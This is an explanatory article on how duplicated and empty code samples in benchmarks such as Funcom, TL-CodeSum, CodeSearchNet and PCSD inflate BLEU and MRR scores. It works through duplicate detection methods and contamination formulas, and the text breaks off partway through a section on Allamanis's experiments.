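# How duplicated and empty samples in code benchmarks inflate the scores of language models

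## The benchmarks and how they are scored

A code benchmark is a collection of program code with known correct answers, on which researchers train and test language models. Two of the older kinds measure code summarisation, where a model writes a short description of a piece of code, and code search, where a model finds the piece of code that fits a description. The makers of these benchmarks collected the samples automatically from public repositories, mostly on GitHub. Public code is repetitive because programmers copy methods between projects and tools generate routine methods in bulk. Some methods are also empty, with a name and a comment but no statements. Duplicated and empty samples can raise or lower a model's score without any change in its skill at the task. The size of the effect depends on how the makers of a dataset filtered and divided it, and on how the score is calculated.

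Most of the evidence comes from four datasets dating from 2017 to 2019: Funcom, TL-CodeSum, CodeSearchNet and a Python set that later papers call PCSD. The 2024 survey *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* still lists the first three, and PCSD's parent corpus, as commonly used for summarisation.

### Comments as summaries and as queries

Here is a small Java method from Funcom:

```java
public Config tokenUrl(String tokenUrl) {
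    this.tokenUrl = tokenUrl;
    return this;
}
```

The method's comment, which Funcom gives in lower case, is "sets the token url". The method and its comment form one code-comment pair. In summarisation, the model receives the method and produces a sentence, and a program compares that sentence with the comment, which is the reference summary. In code search, the comment is the query, and the model has to rank this method above many others.

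*A Neural Model for Generating Natural Language Summaries of Program Subroutines* (LeClair, Jiang and McMillan, 2019), the Funcom paper, shows several models' summaries of this method. One matches the comment exactly. Another, "returns the url of the token", has most of the right words but gets the method's purpose wrong.

Comments took on both roles because they were free. Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, considered it economically infeasible to have experts annotate enough code to train a large model, so they used documentation as a lower-quality proxy. The hand-annotated corpora of the time were small. Miceli Barone and Sennrich (2017), in *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings*, put them at a few hundred to under 20,000 examples. Programming conventions also make comments easy to extract. Java programmers write Javadoc comments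 directly above a method, and by convention the first sentence summarises what the method does. Python programmers put a documentation string, or docstring, inside the function.

Comments are a weaker proxy for search queries than for summaries, because they do describe the code but hardly anyone types them into a search box. Husain and colleagues noted that the same person often wrote the code and the comment at the same time and in the same vocabulary, that some comments are out of date, and that some are not in English.

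### Building the four datasets

LeClair and colleagues built Funcom from Sourcerer, an archive of over 51 million Java methods. They decided against adding newer projects from GitHub because renamed projects and cloned code would have created overlaps with the archive that they could not remove. They kept methods with a Javadoc comment, cut the comment at the first full stop (or at the first line break if there was no full stop), and dropped comments in languages other than English. This left about 4 million methods. They then removed every method from files with phrases such as "generated by", which usually mark the output of a code-writing tool. This removed roughly 2 million methods, half the dataset, of which only about 100,000 were distinct. They put one copy of each distinct method back, in the training set only, because the comments were often still meaningful. They describe no further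 search for duplicates among the methods that passed the phrase filter.

They also split the data by project, so all methods of a project go into the same set. LeClair and McMillan (2019) explain in *Recommendations for Datasets for Source Code Summarization* that methods from one project share vocabulary and patterns, and that a project may contain several versions of a method under one name, so splitting them across sets lets the model train on methods very similar to the test samples.

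The TL-CodeSum dataset, named after a model, comes from *Summarizing source code with transferred API knowledge* by Hu, Li and colleagues (2018). They collected Java projects that were created on GitHub in 2015 and 2016 and had at least 20 stars, and paired each method with the first sentence of its Javadoc comment. They removed getters and setters (methods that only read or write one field), constructors, tests and overriding methods, reasoning that their comments are easy to predict. They mention no filter for duplicates. They then shuffled the pairs and split them into three sets by method, so two methods from the same file can end up in different sets. Their paper gives the dataset's size as 69,708 pairs, a number later authors often repeat. In *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) counted 87,136 pairs in the public release, whose training set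 alone has exactly 69,708.

CodeSearchNet had the most thorough filtering of the four. Husain and colleagues collected functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby from GitHub projects that at least one other project depends on, leaving out forks (copies of a whole repository). They cut each piece of documentation to its first paragraph to make it closer in length to a query. They removed functions shorter than three lines, which excludes many getters, setters and unimplemented methods. They also removed constructors, functions with "test" in the name, and standard methods such as Java's `toString`. Finally, they kept one copy from each group of exact duplicates or near-duplicates (code that is highly similar but not identical). About 2 million documented functions remained. Husain and colleagues state only the proportions of the data split, but Shi, Wang and colleagues describe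 it as a split by project.

A score "on CodeSearchNet" may refer to a smaller version of the dataset. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a suite of ten code tasks, filtered the data again for quality. Its Java training set has 164,923 pairs, compared with about 454,000 in the original.

PCSD is derived from the corpus of Miceli Barone and Sennrich, who extracted 150,370 top-level Python functions with docstrings from GitHub. After removing duplicates by a criterion they do not specify, they had 113,108 examples for their training, validation and test sets. In *Improving Automatic Source Code Summarization via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used a version of the corpus with 108,726 pairs, which they shuffled and split again by method. *Are We Building on the Rock?* (Shi, Mu and colleagues, 2022) examined a version with 105,540 pairs.

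| Dataset | Pairs | Split (training/validation/test) | Duplicate filter | Length filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funcom | 2,149,121 Java | by project, 90/5/5 | surplus copies of auto-generated methods | code up to 100 words, comment 3 to 13 words |
| TL-CodeSum | 87,136 Java | by method, 80/10/10 | none mentioned | comment of at least 2 words |
| CodeSearchNet | about 2 million in six languages, 496,688 of them Java | by project, 80/10/10 | exact and near-duplicates | code of at least 3 lines, documentation of at least 3 tokens |
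| PCSD | 105,540 Python | by method, 60/20/20 | duplicate examples, in the parent corpus | none mentioned |

### BLEU, worked by hand

The usual score for a generated summary is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It takes no account of meaning. It measures how many word sequences of one to four words the generated text shares with the reference:

```
p_n  = matching n-word sequences / all n-word sequences in the generated text
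BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)
BP   = 1              if the generated text is longer than the reference
       e^(1 − r/c)    otherwise
```

Here c is the length of the generated text and r the length of the reference. The fourth root makes the score a geometric mean of the four precisions, which papers usually write in the equivalent form of the exponential of the mean logarithm. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, a model could output a single word that is likely to be in the reference and get perfect precision for it. Matches are also "clipped", meaning that a sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so that repeating a common word does not raise the score. Scores in papers are this result multiplied by 100.

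The wrong summary from above, "returns the url of the token", has six words. Three of them match the reference, "sets the token url": "url", "token" and one "the". The second "the" does not count because the reference has only one, so p_1 is 3/6. Of the five two-word sequences, only "the token" occurs in the reference, so p_2 is 1/5. No sequence of three or four words matches, so p_3 is 0/4 and p_4 is 0/3. BP is 1 because the generated text is longer than the reference. Because the product contains a zero, BLEU is 0, the same as for a summary that shares no words with the reference.

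Such zeros are common with one-line comments, and smoothing is the usual remedy. One popular form of smoothing adds 1 to the numerator and the denominator of every precision from p_2 upwards. The four values become 3/6, 2/6, 1/5 and 1/4, and the score rises from 0 to 30.2. On a scale from Google that Shi, Wang and colleagues reprint, scores of 30 to 40 mean "understandable to good translations", even though the sentence scored here misdescribes the method.

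A second choice is how to combine the scores of many summaries into one figure. Sentence-level BLEU scores each summary separately and averages the results. Corpus-level BLEU adds up the matches and sequences across the test set and applies the formula once, so long summaries weigh more than short ones. Suppose a test set has two pairs with the same reference, "sets the token url", and a model outputs exactly that for one pair and "returns the url of the token" for the other. Sentence-level BLEU without smoothing gives 100 and 0, an average of 50. With add-one smoothing, it gives 100 and 30.2, an average of 65.1. At the corpus level, the precisions are 7/10, 4/8, 2/6 and 1/4, which give a score of 41.3.

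### Why scores from different papers do not compare

Shi, Wang and colleagues measured this spread by training five models on TL-CodeSum and scoring each model's outputs with six BLEU variants from earlier papers. Three of the models illustrate the pattern: Deepcom, which reads a flattened syntax tree of the code; CodeNN, an early neural model that reads only the code's tokens; and Astattgru, which LeClair and colleagues published with Funcom.

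| Variant | Level | Smoothing | Deepcom | CodeNN | Astattgru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-DM | sentence | none, NLTK 3.2.4 | 40.18 | 51.98 | 50.87 |
| BLEU-DC | sentence | "method 4", NLTK 3.2.4 | 24.46 | 36.50 | 35.77 |
| BLEU-NCS | sentence | adds 1 to all precisions | 22.26 | 33.78 | 32.64 |
| BLEU-CN | sentence | adds 1 from p_2 upwards | 21.18 | 33.07 | 31.98 |
| BLEU-RC | sentence | none, apart from tiny constants against division by zero | 13.74 | 26.32 | 25.87 |
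| BLEU-FC | corpus | none | 12.14 | 26.04 | 27.11 |

Deepcom's outputs score from 12.14 to 40.18, depending on the scoring variant. The variant also affects how models rank, since CodeNN beats Astattgru on five variants and loses on the other one.

Part of the spread comes from bugs in NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit), a widely used Python package. Versions 3.2.x miscalculated unsmoothed BLEU by leaving zero precisions out of the geometric mean. In the worked example, they would average only 1/2 and 1/5 and give a score of 31.6, when the correct score is 0. CodeNN's outputs score 51.98 on BLEU-DM with the faulty version and 26.32 with any later one. Smoothing method 4, which replaces a zero with a small value that depends on the length of the summary, also had bugs. With this method, the same outputs score 36.50 under versions 3.2 to 3.4, 42.39 under 3.5 and 28.35 under 3.6, the first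 release with the fix that Shi, Wang and colleagues submitted. Under version 3.5, a very short summary could score above 100.

The repaired BLEU-DM for CodeNN matches its BLEU-RC to two decimal places, so Deepcom's BLEU-DM would presumably fall from 40.18 to about 13.74, its BLEU-RC. Deepcom's scores on the four variants unaffected by the bugs still range from 12.14 to 22.26, so the highest is nearly twice the lowest.

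This matters because authors compare scores across papers. Deepcom's paper reported 38.17 and Astattgru's reported 19.61, which makes Deepcom look twice as good, but Astattgru scores higher on the same data under all six BLEU variants. Shi, Wang and colleagues also found papers that had copied competitors' scores from earlier publications whose code computed BLEU differently. Differences in the data also affect scores. LeClair and McMillan point to two papers that ran CodeNN on Java methods and reported 6.3 and 25.3. They attribute the gap to differences such as dataset size and how each team split text into tokens and treated rare words.

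To compare the variants, Shi, Wang and colleagues had five annotators rate how close 300 generated summaries were in meaning to their references. BLEU-DC agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement) of about 0.65 on batches of 20 or more summaries. Corpus-level BLEU-FC, the only one of the three NLTK-based variants that had stayed constant across NLTK versions, had a correlation of about 0.4.

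### Mean reciprocal rank

Code search has a simpler score. For each query the model sorts a candidate pool, the set of snippets among which the correct one is hidden, and the score depends only on the position of the correct snippet:

```
MRR = (1/rank_1 + 1/rank_2 + ... + 1/rank_Q) / Q
```

Q is the number of queries. If the correct snippet comes first for one query, second for another and tenth for a third, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. Changes near the top of the list affect the score most. Moving the second query's snippet up one place would add 0.17, while moving the third query's from tenth to fifth would add only 0.03.

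MRR depends on the size of the pool as much as BLEU depends on smoothing, because each additional candidate could rank above the correct snippet. Husain and colleagues ranked each correct function against 999 distractors, and their best model reached an MRR of 0.69 on Python. Lu and colleagues used their entire Python test set of 19,210 functions as the pool and replaced function and variable names with neutral ones. CodeBERT, a later model pre-trained on code, reached 0.27 on that test. The two scores are weak evidence of which model is better, since both the pool and the names changed.

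### Where the copies lie

Both scores are averages over a test set (corpus-level BLEU is a pooled version of one), and copies can disturb such an average from either side of the split. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, distinguishes three kinds by location. His definitions concern whole files, but they carry over to single methods:

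- In-train duplicates are copies of one another within the training set. They make the model weight one sample several times over as it learns.
- In-test duplicates are copies within the test set. They make the average count one success or failure several times.
- Cross-set duplicates are samples in the test set with a copy in the training set. The model has already seen the code, and usually its comment too, so a good answer may be a matter of memory.

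Whether duplicates are in-train or cross-set depends on how the dataset is split. If one method occurs three times in a dataset of ten, the duplication factor, or share of surplus copies, is 2/10 under any split. If all three copies fall into the training set, they are in-train duplicates and the test set has none. If one falls into the test set and the others into the training set, it is a cross-set duplicate. Splitting by project keeps copies within a project together, but code that programmers have copied from one project to another can still end up in both sets. TL-CodeSum shuffles its pairs instead of splitting them by project, and it does not filter out duplicates.

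## Detecting and counting copies and empty methods

The number of copies in a dataset depends on what counts as a copy. Two methods may match character for character, or differ only in their line breaks or in a few names. Researchers find identical methods by hashing and near-identical ones by comparing tokens, often with a faster approximation called MinHash. Empty and auto-generated methods are easier to find, because a program can recognise each one without looking at the rest of the dataset.

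### Hashing finds exact duplicates

To find exact duplicates, a program first normalises every method by deleting differences that do not matter. It then turns each result into a hash, a short number that is always the same for identical texts and almost never the same for different ones. The program treats methods with equal hashes as exact duplicates. It needs only one pass through the dataset, however large.

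Karaman and Akarsu (2025) describe a typical version in *Code2Doc*. To build a dataset of documented functions in five languages, they deleted the comments, collapsed the whitespace, hashed what remained and kept the first function with each hash.

The following method, which counts how often a word occurs in a text, shows what hashing can and cannot find:

```java
public static int countMatches(String text, String word) {
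    int count = 0;
    int index = text.indexOf(word);
    while (index != -1) {
        count = count + 1;
        index = text.indexOf(word, index + word.length());
    }
    return count;
}
```

Suppose three other projects contain copies of the method. The first copy has its opening braces on separate lines and an added comment. The second has an extra line, `log.debug(count);`, before the return statement. In the third, `count` has become `total` and `index` has become `position`. Hashing detects only the first copy, because changing anything except line breaks and comments gives a different hash.

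Comparing code after collapsing whitespace can still miss copies that differ only in layout, because collapsing does not add a space where there was none. For example, `word){` and `word) {` remain different. Miceli Barone and Sennrich avoided this problem in their Python corpus by parsing each function and printing it again in a uniform layout.

Normalisation can also delete too much. Funcom's preprocessed code is lowercase and has no punctuation. In an example from Shi, Mu and colleagues, the statement `return Math.round(quality);` becomes "return math round quality". Hashing code in this form would count methods that differ only in an operator as duplicates, since `count + 1` and `count - 1` both become "count 1".

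### Comparing tokens finds near-duplicates

Allamanis adapted his method for near-duplicates from SourcererCC, a tool that finds copied code in large collections. It works on whole files, or on single methods where a dataset consists of methods:

1. Keep the identifiers (names of variables, methods and types) and the literals (numbers and strings), and drop keywords, operators and punctuation.
2. Build a set of the distinct tokens, and a multiset that also records how often each token occurs.
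3. For every two items, compute the Jaccard similarity of their sets and of their multisets.
4. Treat the two items as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.

Jaccard similarity is the share of tokens that two items have in common:

```
J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

The intersection of two multisets takes the smaller of the two counts for each token, and the union takes the larger. The multiset condition separates items that use the same few names a very different number of times, such as a method that calls `put` twice and one that calls it forty times.

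The method `countMatches` has 24 identifiers and literals, of which 10 are distinct. Compared with the original, its copies score as follows:

| Copy | Set similarity | Multiset similarity | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| one line added | 10/12 = 0.83 | 24/27 = 0.89 | yes |
| `count` renamed | 9/11 = 0.82 | 20/28 = 0.71 | yes |
| `count` and `index` renamed | 8/12 = 0.67 | 16/32 = 0.50 | no |

Renaming one variable leaves the copy just above both thresholds, and renaming two takes it well below them, although the method still does the same thing. The comparison can also miss a change that breaks the method. Changing `count + 1` to `count - 1` would do so, but both similarities would be 1 because the comparison ignores operators and the order of tokens.

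Allamanis took the thresholds from SourcererCC's default values and from experiments on a C# dataset, and found that the results were not very sensitive to them. To check precision, he inspected 100 random pairs of reported duplicates from a JavaScript corpus and 100 from a Java corpus. All 200 were real duplicates, so the false-alarm rate is below about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level. He did not measure how many duplicates the detector misses. The pairs were whole files, which he calls a relatively easy case. Precision may be lower for single methods because they have fewer tokens.

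Allamanis skipped items with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, because short pieces of code can easily share most of their names by chance. The Funcom method `tokenUrl` from the previous section has only six. Most getters, setters and empty methods also fall below the limit, so this technique can't detect copies of the methods that programmers and tools repeat most. In Miceli Barone and Sennrich's corpus, half of the function bodies have 40 tokens or fewer, counting all tokens and not just identifiers.

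The program also treats similarity as transitive. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C would fail the similarity test if compared directly. Allamanis found that this shortcut did not affect accuracy.

### MinHash avoids comparing every pair

Comparing every item with every other soon becomes too slow as a dataset grows. In the slides for a talk, *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, Lopes calculated that comparing 262 million JavaScript files at 10 milliseconds per comparison would take almost 22 million years, or half that if each pair is compared only once. Allamanis's program is much faster and needed five hours for 112,000 files on a 16-core machine. But Funcom's 2.1 million methods form 2.3 trillion pairs, which would take about 77 days at the same pace.

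MinHash replaces each set of tokens with a short signature. It applies a hash function to every token in the set and records the smallest value, then repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions. For each function, the probability that two sets have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, because every token in the union of the two sets is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the two minimums match only if that token is in both sets. If 80 of the 100 values match, the estimated similarity is 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04.

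Signatures make each comparison cheaper, but there are still as many pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing solves this by cutting every signature into b bands of r values each. Two items become a candidate pair if all the values in at least one band agree. The program finds such pairs by looking up bands in a table, so it never touches most of the other pairs. For two items with similarity J, the probability of becoming a candidate pair follows in three steps:

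```
one band agrees completely:    J^r
no band agrees completely:     (1 − J^r)^b
at least one band agrees:      1 − (1 − J^r)^b
```

With 20 bands of 5 values, J = 0.5 gives 1 − (1 − 0.03125)^20, or 47%. At J = 0.8 the result is over 99.9%. The same 100 values in 10 bands of 10 give a much stricter filter:

| Similarity J | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | under 0.01% |
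| 0.5 | 47% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The stricter setting produces few false candidates but misses a third of the pairs at J = 0.8. Using the generous setting and then computing the exact similarity of each candidate pair is therefore safer, because false candidates add only computing time. The copy of `countMatches` with two renamed variables has a 94% chance of becoming a candidate under the generous setting, and the exact check would then reject it.

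Karaman and Akarsu left out the exact check. They went through their functions once and discarded each one for which the index returned a similar earlier function, so errors in the approximation affected which functions they kept. They also ignored how often each token occurs. Similarity also depends on whether keywords count as tokens. Counting them would raise the similarity between the original and the copy with two renamed variables from 0.67 (8 of 12 distinct tokens shared) to 0.76 (13 of 17). A threshold of 0.8 can therefore be stricter in one tool than in another.

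MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity, so it has the same limitations. Neither detects semantic duplicates, which are samples that do the same thing with different code.

### CAT's rules for empty methods and other noise

The most detailed counts for summarisation datasets come from CAT (Code-comment cleAning Tool), a set of if-else rules by Shi, Mu and colleagues. To identify kinds of noise, nine people read random samples of code-comment pairs from Funcom, TL-CodeSum, the Java part of CodeSearchNet, and PCSD, in rounds of 40 pairs from each dataset. They stopped after ten rounds (1,600 pairs), when two rounds in a row had produced no new category, and had found twelve categories of noise. Everyone labelled the first round, and their average agreement was high (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

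The rules were written using about 80% of the labelled noise and tested on the rest. Precision is the share of flagged samples that have the defect, and recall is the share of defective samples that the rule flags.

| Category | Defect | Test cases | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial sentence | the comment stops before the end of its first sentence | 41 | 97.5 | 95.1 |
| Verbose sentence | the comment runs on past its first sentence | 18 | 94.7 | 100 |
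| Content tampering | HTML tags or web addresses are left in the comment | 27 | 92.9 | 96.3 |
| Over-splitting | a name such as `jTextField` appears as "j text field" | 21 | 90.9 | 95.2 |
| Non-literal | the comment was partly in another language, and only the English words remain | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Interrogation | the comment is a question | 9 | 100 | 88.9 |
| Under development | the comment is a to-do note or a placeholder | 57 | 91.5 | 94.7 |
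| Empty function | the body has no statements | 7 | 100 | 100 |
| Commented-out method | a disabled method serves as the comment for the next one | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Block-comment code | the code contains comments | 13 | 100 | 92.3 |
| Auto code | the method is a getter, setter, test or similar routine method | 46 | 97.7 | 93.5 |
| Duplicated code | the sample is an exact match of another | 6 | 100 | 100 |

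Many of the rules check for simple signs, such as a question mark, "todo" or a character outside the basic Latin set. The rule for partial and verbose sentences needs the original source files. It reads the raw comment line by line until it has a complete sentence, then compares that sentence with the comment in the dataset. In one Funcom sample, the comment is "returns the high value", but the programmer's sentence continued on the next line with "for an item within a series".

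CAT repairs damaged sentences, leftover tags and split names, and deletes samples with empty, auto-generated or duplicated code. One empty method in Funcom is `protected void end(){}`, with the comment "Specifies the behaviour of the automaton in its end state". A model cannot learn this description from the code because the method body is empty. Shi, Mu and colleagues regard such methods as technical debt, work that a programmer has put off.

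The accuracy figures for empty methods and duplicates are perfect, but they are based on only seven and six cases, respectively. With seven successes out of seven, the true recall could be as low as 59% at the 95% confidence level, and with six out of six, as low as 54%. The test was also not fully independent, because Shi, Mu and colleagues kept adjusting the rules until the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, exceeded 90%.

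The test also gives little information about recall for duplicates. The readers labelled 22 of the 1,600 pairs as duplicates, but at the rates that CAT later measured in the full datasets, there should have been about 82, most of them from TL-CodeSum. The readers probably missed the rest because nobody can recognise a duplicate in a sample if its twin is elsewhere in the dataset. The counts are much closer for other code defects. The readers found 44 pairs with comments in the code, the same number that CAT's rates predict, and 179 auto-generated methods, compared with a predicted 161. A program that compares strings will find every exact match, so the lack of information about recall matters less than it seems.

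The readers labelled 21 methods as empty, though, about twice as many as CAT's rates predict. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference, so CAT may miss some methods that a person would call empty, although it found all seven in the test. It is not obvious which methods count as empty. A Java method whose only statement is `return null;` has a body but may do no more than an empty one. A Python function must contain at least one statement, and programmers often use `pass`, which does nothing.

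### How common each defect is

Applied to the full datasets, CAT gave the following percentages:

| Share of pairs (%) | Funcom | TL-CodeSum | CodeSearchNet Java | PCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any noise | 65.8 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 31.2 |
| Any comment defect | 40.9 | 25.4 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| Over-splitting | 24.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Partial sentence | 17.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 15.9 |
| Content tampering | 9.7 | 3.2 | 24.4 | 0.5 |
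| Verbose sentence | 0.0 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 7.8 |
| Any code defect | 40.7 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| Auto-generated method | 29.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Comments in the code | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exact duplicate | 0.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Empty method | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The table leaves out four rarer categories. The rows do not add up to the totals because one pair can have several defects.

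Exact duplicates and empty methods together make up at most 2.2% of Funcom, although 65.8% of the dataset is noisy. Funcom has about as many code defects as comment defects because it contains many auto-generated methods. In CodeSearchNet Java and PCSD, nearly all the noise consists of damaged comments, and the damage comes mostly from how the datasets' makers extracted them. TL-CodeSum is the only one of the four datasets in which exact duplicates are a large part of the noise.

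These differences largely come from the makers' filters, which were thorough for CodeSearchNet but did not cover duplicates in TL-CodeSum. In Funcom, CAT flags 0.6% of pairs as duplicates (roughly 12,900) and 1.6% as empty methods (about 34,000), although Shi, Wang and colleagues treat the dataset as free of duplicates.

CAT flags 29.8% of the methods in Funcom as auto-generated, or about 640,000, although LeClair and colleagues' filter had left only about 100,000. The counts differ because the filter looked for files written by a tool, while CAT flags any getter, setter, `toString` method or test, even ones a programmer typed by hand. For example, Funcom includes the test method `testConstructor`, whose comment, "test the constructor", only repeats its name.

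### Duplicates in other collections of code

Allamanis applied his token method to ten collections of code that researchers had used to train models. The collections' creators had all taken steps to remove exact copies of files, but the duplication factor, the share of surplus copies, still ranged from 4.7% to 68.7%. The last column gives the share of test items that would have a copy in the training set after a random split into 60% training and 40% test data.

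| Corpus | Sample unit | Items | Duplication factor (%) | Test items with a copy in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-Small | file | 79,800 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Python-150k | file | 126,000 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Python docstrings v1 | function | 105,200 | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| C#-19 | file | 28,300 | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Java-Large | file | 1,863,400 | 20.2 | 24.1 |
| Python Autocomplete | function | 70,400 | 20.3 | 24.5 |
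| JavaScript-150k | file | 112,000 | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Java GitHub Corpus | file | 1,853,700 | 24.8 | 29.6 |
| Python docstrings v2 | function | 194,600 | 31.5 | 37.4 |
| Concode | method | 229,300 | 68.7 | 77.8 |

Small collections from a few selected projects tend to have fewer duplicates. Three of the four collections of single functions or methods have a duplication factor above 20%, and Allamanis suspects that the factors for the other collections might also rise if he cut their files into methods. In Java-Large, the share of test files with a copy in the training set falls from 24.1% to 8.9% when the files are split by project, as the dataset's makers did.

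Most of the duplicates Allamanis looked at had the same file name. In JavaScript-150k, most were different versions of the same file, or configuration files with different values. Java-Large had more exact copies and boilerplate code. In the C# collection, many duplicates were auto-generated files within a single project.

Unfiltered public code is far more repetitive. In *DéjàVu*, Lopes and colleagues (2017) examined 428 million Java, C and C++, Python and JavaScript files from GitHub and found that only 85 million were distinct, so 80% were copies. Much of the duplication is in JavaScript, which accounts for 262 million of the files, only 6% of them distinct. Allamanis attributes the lower figures in his ten collections to their smaller size and to their makers' filtering, which had removed some exact copies and most of the less popular projects.

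### Why counts for the same dataset disagree

Published counts can differ by a factor of two and all be correct. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 methods contains 1,000 pairs of duplicate methods. The surplus copies, one per pair, make up 10% of the dataset, but 20% of the methods have a duplicate. If a random 80% of the methods go into the training set, the other copy of each duplicated test method has an 80% chance of being there, so about 16% of the test set consists of cross-set duplicates. This is also why the last column in the table above is higher than the duplication factor in every row.

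CAT's figure for exact duplicates in TL-CodeSum is 18.4%, and Shi, Wang and colleagues give 20%. But when they removed the duplicates from the test set, it shrank by 26%, from 8,714 pairs to 6,449. The figures are compatible. If every group of duplicates had three members, a duplication factor of 18.4% would mean that 27.6% of all pairs belong to a group. After a random split with 80% of the pairs in the training set, 96% of the test pairs that belong to a group would have a copy in the training set, which comes to 26.5% of the test set. The actual group sizes surely vary, but the example shows that a whole-corpus figure can understate the overlap that affects a test score.

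Shi, Mu and colleagues' cleaned TL-CodeSum test set has 7,584 pairs, so all of CAT's rules together removed only 13%. This is probably because CAT keeps one member of each group of copies, and sometimes it keeps the test copy and deletes the training copies. Such a test set can still overlap with the original training set, even if it doesn't overlap with the cleaned one. This matters for their experiment of retraining models on cleaned data, because they used the same cleaned test set for models trained on the original data.

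The difference between exact and near matching also explains why CAT reports 1.5% exact duplicates in PCSD, while Allamanis found a duplication factor of 9.2% in Python docstrings v1. The two datasets appear to be versions of one corpus. Allamanis cites Miceli Barone and Sennrich as the source of his, and PCSD goes back to the same corpus through *Improving Automatic Source Code Summarization via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The comparison is only approximate because Allamanis left out short functions, but it suggests that exact matching misses most of the copies in this corpus, perhaps five out of six. Miceli Barone and Sennrich had already removed duplicates once, which probably eliminated the copies that were easiest to detect.

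The 9.2% figure includes only surplus copies. Allamanis also lists 17,000 duplicate groups for this corpus, with an average of 2.3 functions each, but that would mean 22,000 surplus copies, or 21% of the corpus. The figures agree if 17,000 is the number of functions in the groups rather than the number of groups. There would then be about 7,400 groups and 9,600 surplus copies, which is close to 9.2% of the corpus, and 16% of the functions in the corpus would have at least one near-duplicate.

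### An unsupported figure for CodeSearchNet

Some recent papers give a much higher figure for CodeSearchNet than CAT's 0.0%. In *Beyond Retrieval*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) write that Karaman and Akarsu report 15 to 25% near-duplication between test and training data in "CodeSearchNet-style data". Karaman and Akarsu give this range but did not measure it. They attribute it to "studies of CodeSearchNet" and cite only Allamanis, whose paper came out in 2018, a year before CodeSearchNet, and contains no figure for it.

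Karaman and Akarsu do not report how many functions they removed from their own dataset as duplicates. They kept 13,358 of 52,069 functions (25.6%), but their four stages of filtering also covered length, documentation quality and signs of AI-written text.

CAT's 0.0% covers only exact duplicates in the Java part, so it does not refute the range. Still, a high rate of near-duplicates would be surprising, because Husain and colleagues, including Allamanis, removed near-duplicates when they built the dataset. Settling the question would take a near-duplicate search across the published training and test sets, with a stated threshold and a rule for short functions.

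## How copies shared by training and test sets raise the score

The effect of copies on a score depends on how many test samples are copies and how much better the model does on them than on new code. To measure that advantage, researchers score a model on a test set with its copies and again without them. On TL-CodeSum, where exact copies make up about a quarter of the test set, removing them lowered corpus-level BLEU by 44 to 72%, depending on the model. Most experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2022 and used models far smaller than today's.

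### The score as a weighted average

Allamanis derived how copies enter an average. Take a dataset of N samples, M of them distinct. The sample x_i occurs c_i times, and the model scores f(x_i) on it. Each repeated sample consists of a first occurrence and c_i − 1 surplus copies, so the average over all N samples splits into two parts:

```
measured score = (1/N) × Σ c_i × f(x_i)
               = (1/N) × Σ f(x_i)  +  (1/N) × Σ (c_i − 1) × f(x_i)
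               = (1 − d) × unbiased score  +  d × score on surplus copies
```

The sums run over the M distinct samples. The unbiased score is the average over these samples, each counted once, and its weight is M/N. The other N − M samples are the surplus copies, and their weight is (N − M)/N, which is the duplication factor d.

Suppose a test set has ten samples and one method occurs three times, so d is 0.2. A model gets this method and three of the other seven right. Its unbiased score is 4/8, or 50%, but its measured score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60%. If the model gets the repeated method wrong and four of the others right, the unbiased score is still 50%, but the measured score is 40%. In-test duplicates can therefore raise or lower a score. In Allamanis's experiments they made little difference on average.

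Cross-set duplicates need a second formula. If a test method's only copy is in the training set, it is not a surplus copy within the test set and adds nothing to d. What changes is f(x_i), the model's score on that method. Let s be the share of test samples with a copy in the training set:

```
measured score = (1 − s) × score on new samples  +  s × score on seen samples
inflation      = s × (score on seen samples − score on new samples)
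```

Inflation here means the measured score minus the score on new samples. It is almost always positive, because the model was trained on answers that are also in the test set. Suppose the training set contains the `countMatches` method from the previous section with the comment "counts how often a word occurs in a text". Training makes the model likely to output this comment for this code. If a copy of the method is in the test set, the model can repeat the comment without working out what the loop does. For a new method, it has to infer the purpose from the names and the structure, but a matching comment gets the same BLEU score in both cases.

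### Five models with and without copies

Allamanis first measured the effect on code completion, using the 112,000 files of JavaScript-150k that his tool could process. He randomly assigned 50% of the files to the training set, 10% to a validation set and 40% to the test set. The model was a small neural network that predicted the next token from a fixed number of preceding ones. Its vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent tokens.

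He trained the model on data that still contained copies, as most earlier researchers had done, and tested it on two versions of the test set. Both versions kept only one member of each group of copies, which ruled out any effect of in-test duplicates. Only one version included files that had a copy in the training set. Because the trained model was the same, only these cross-set duplicates could explain a difference in score.

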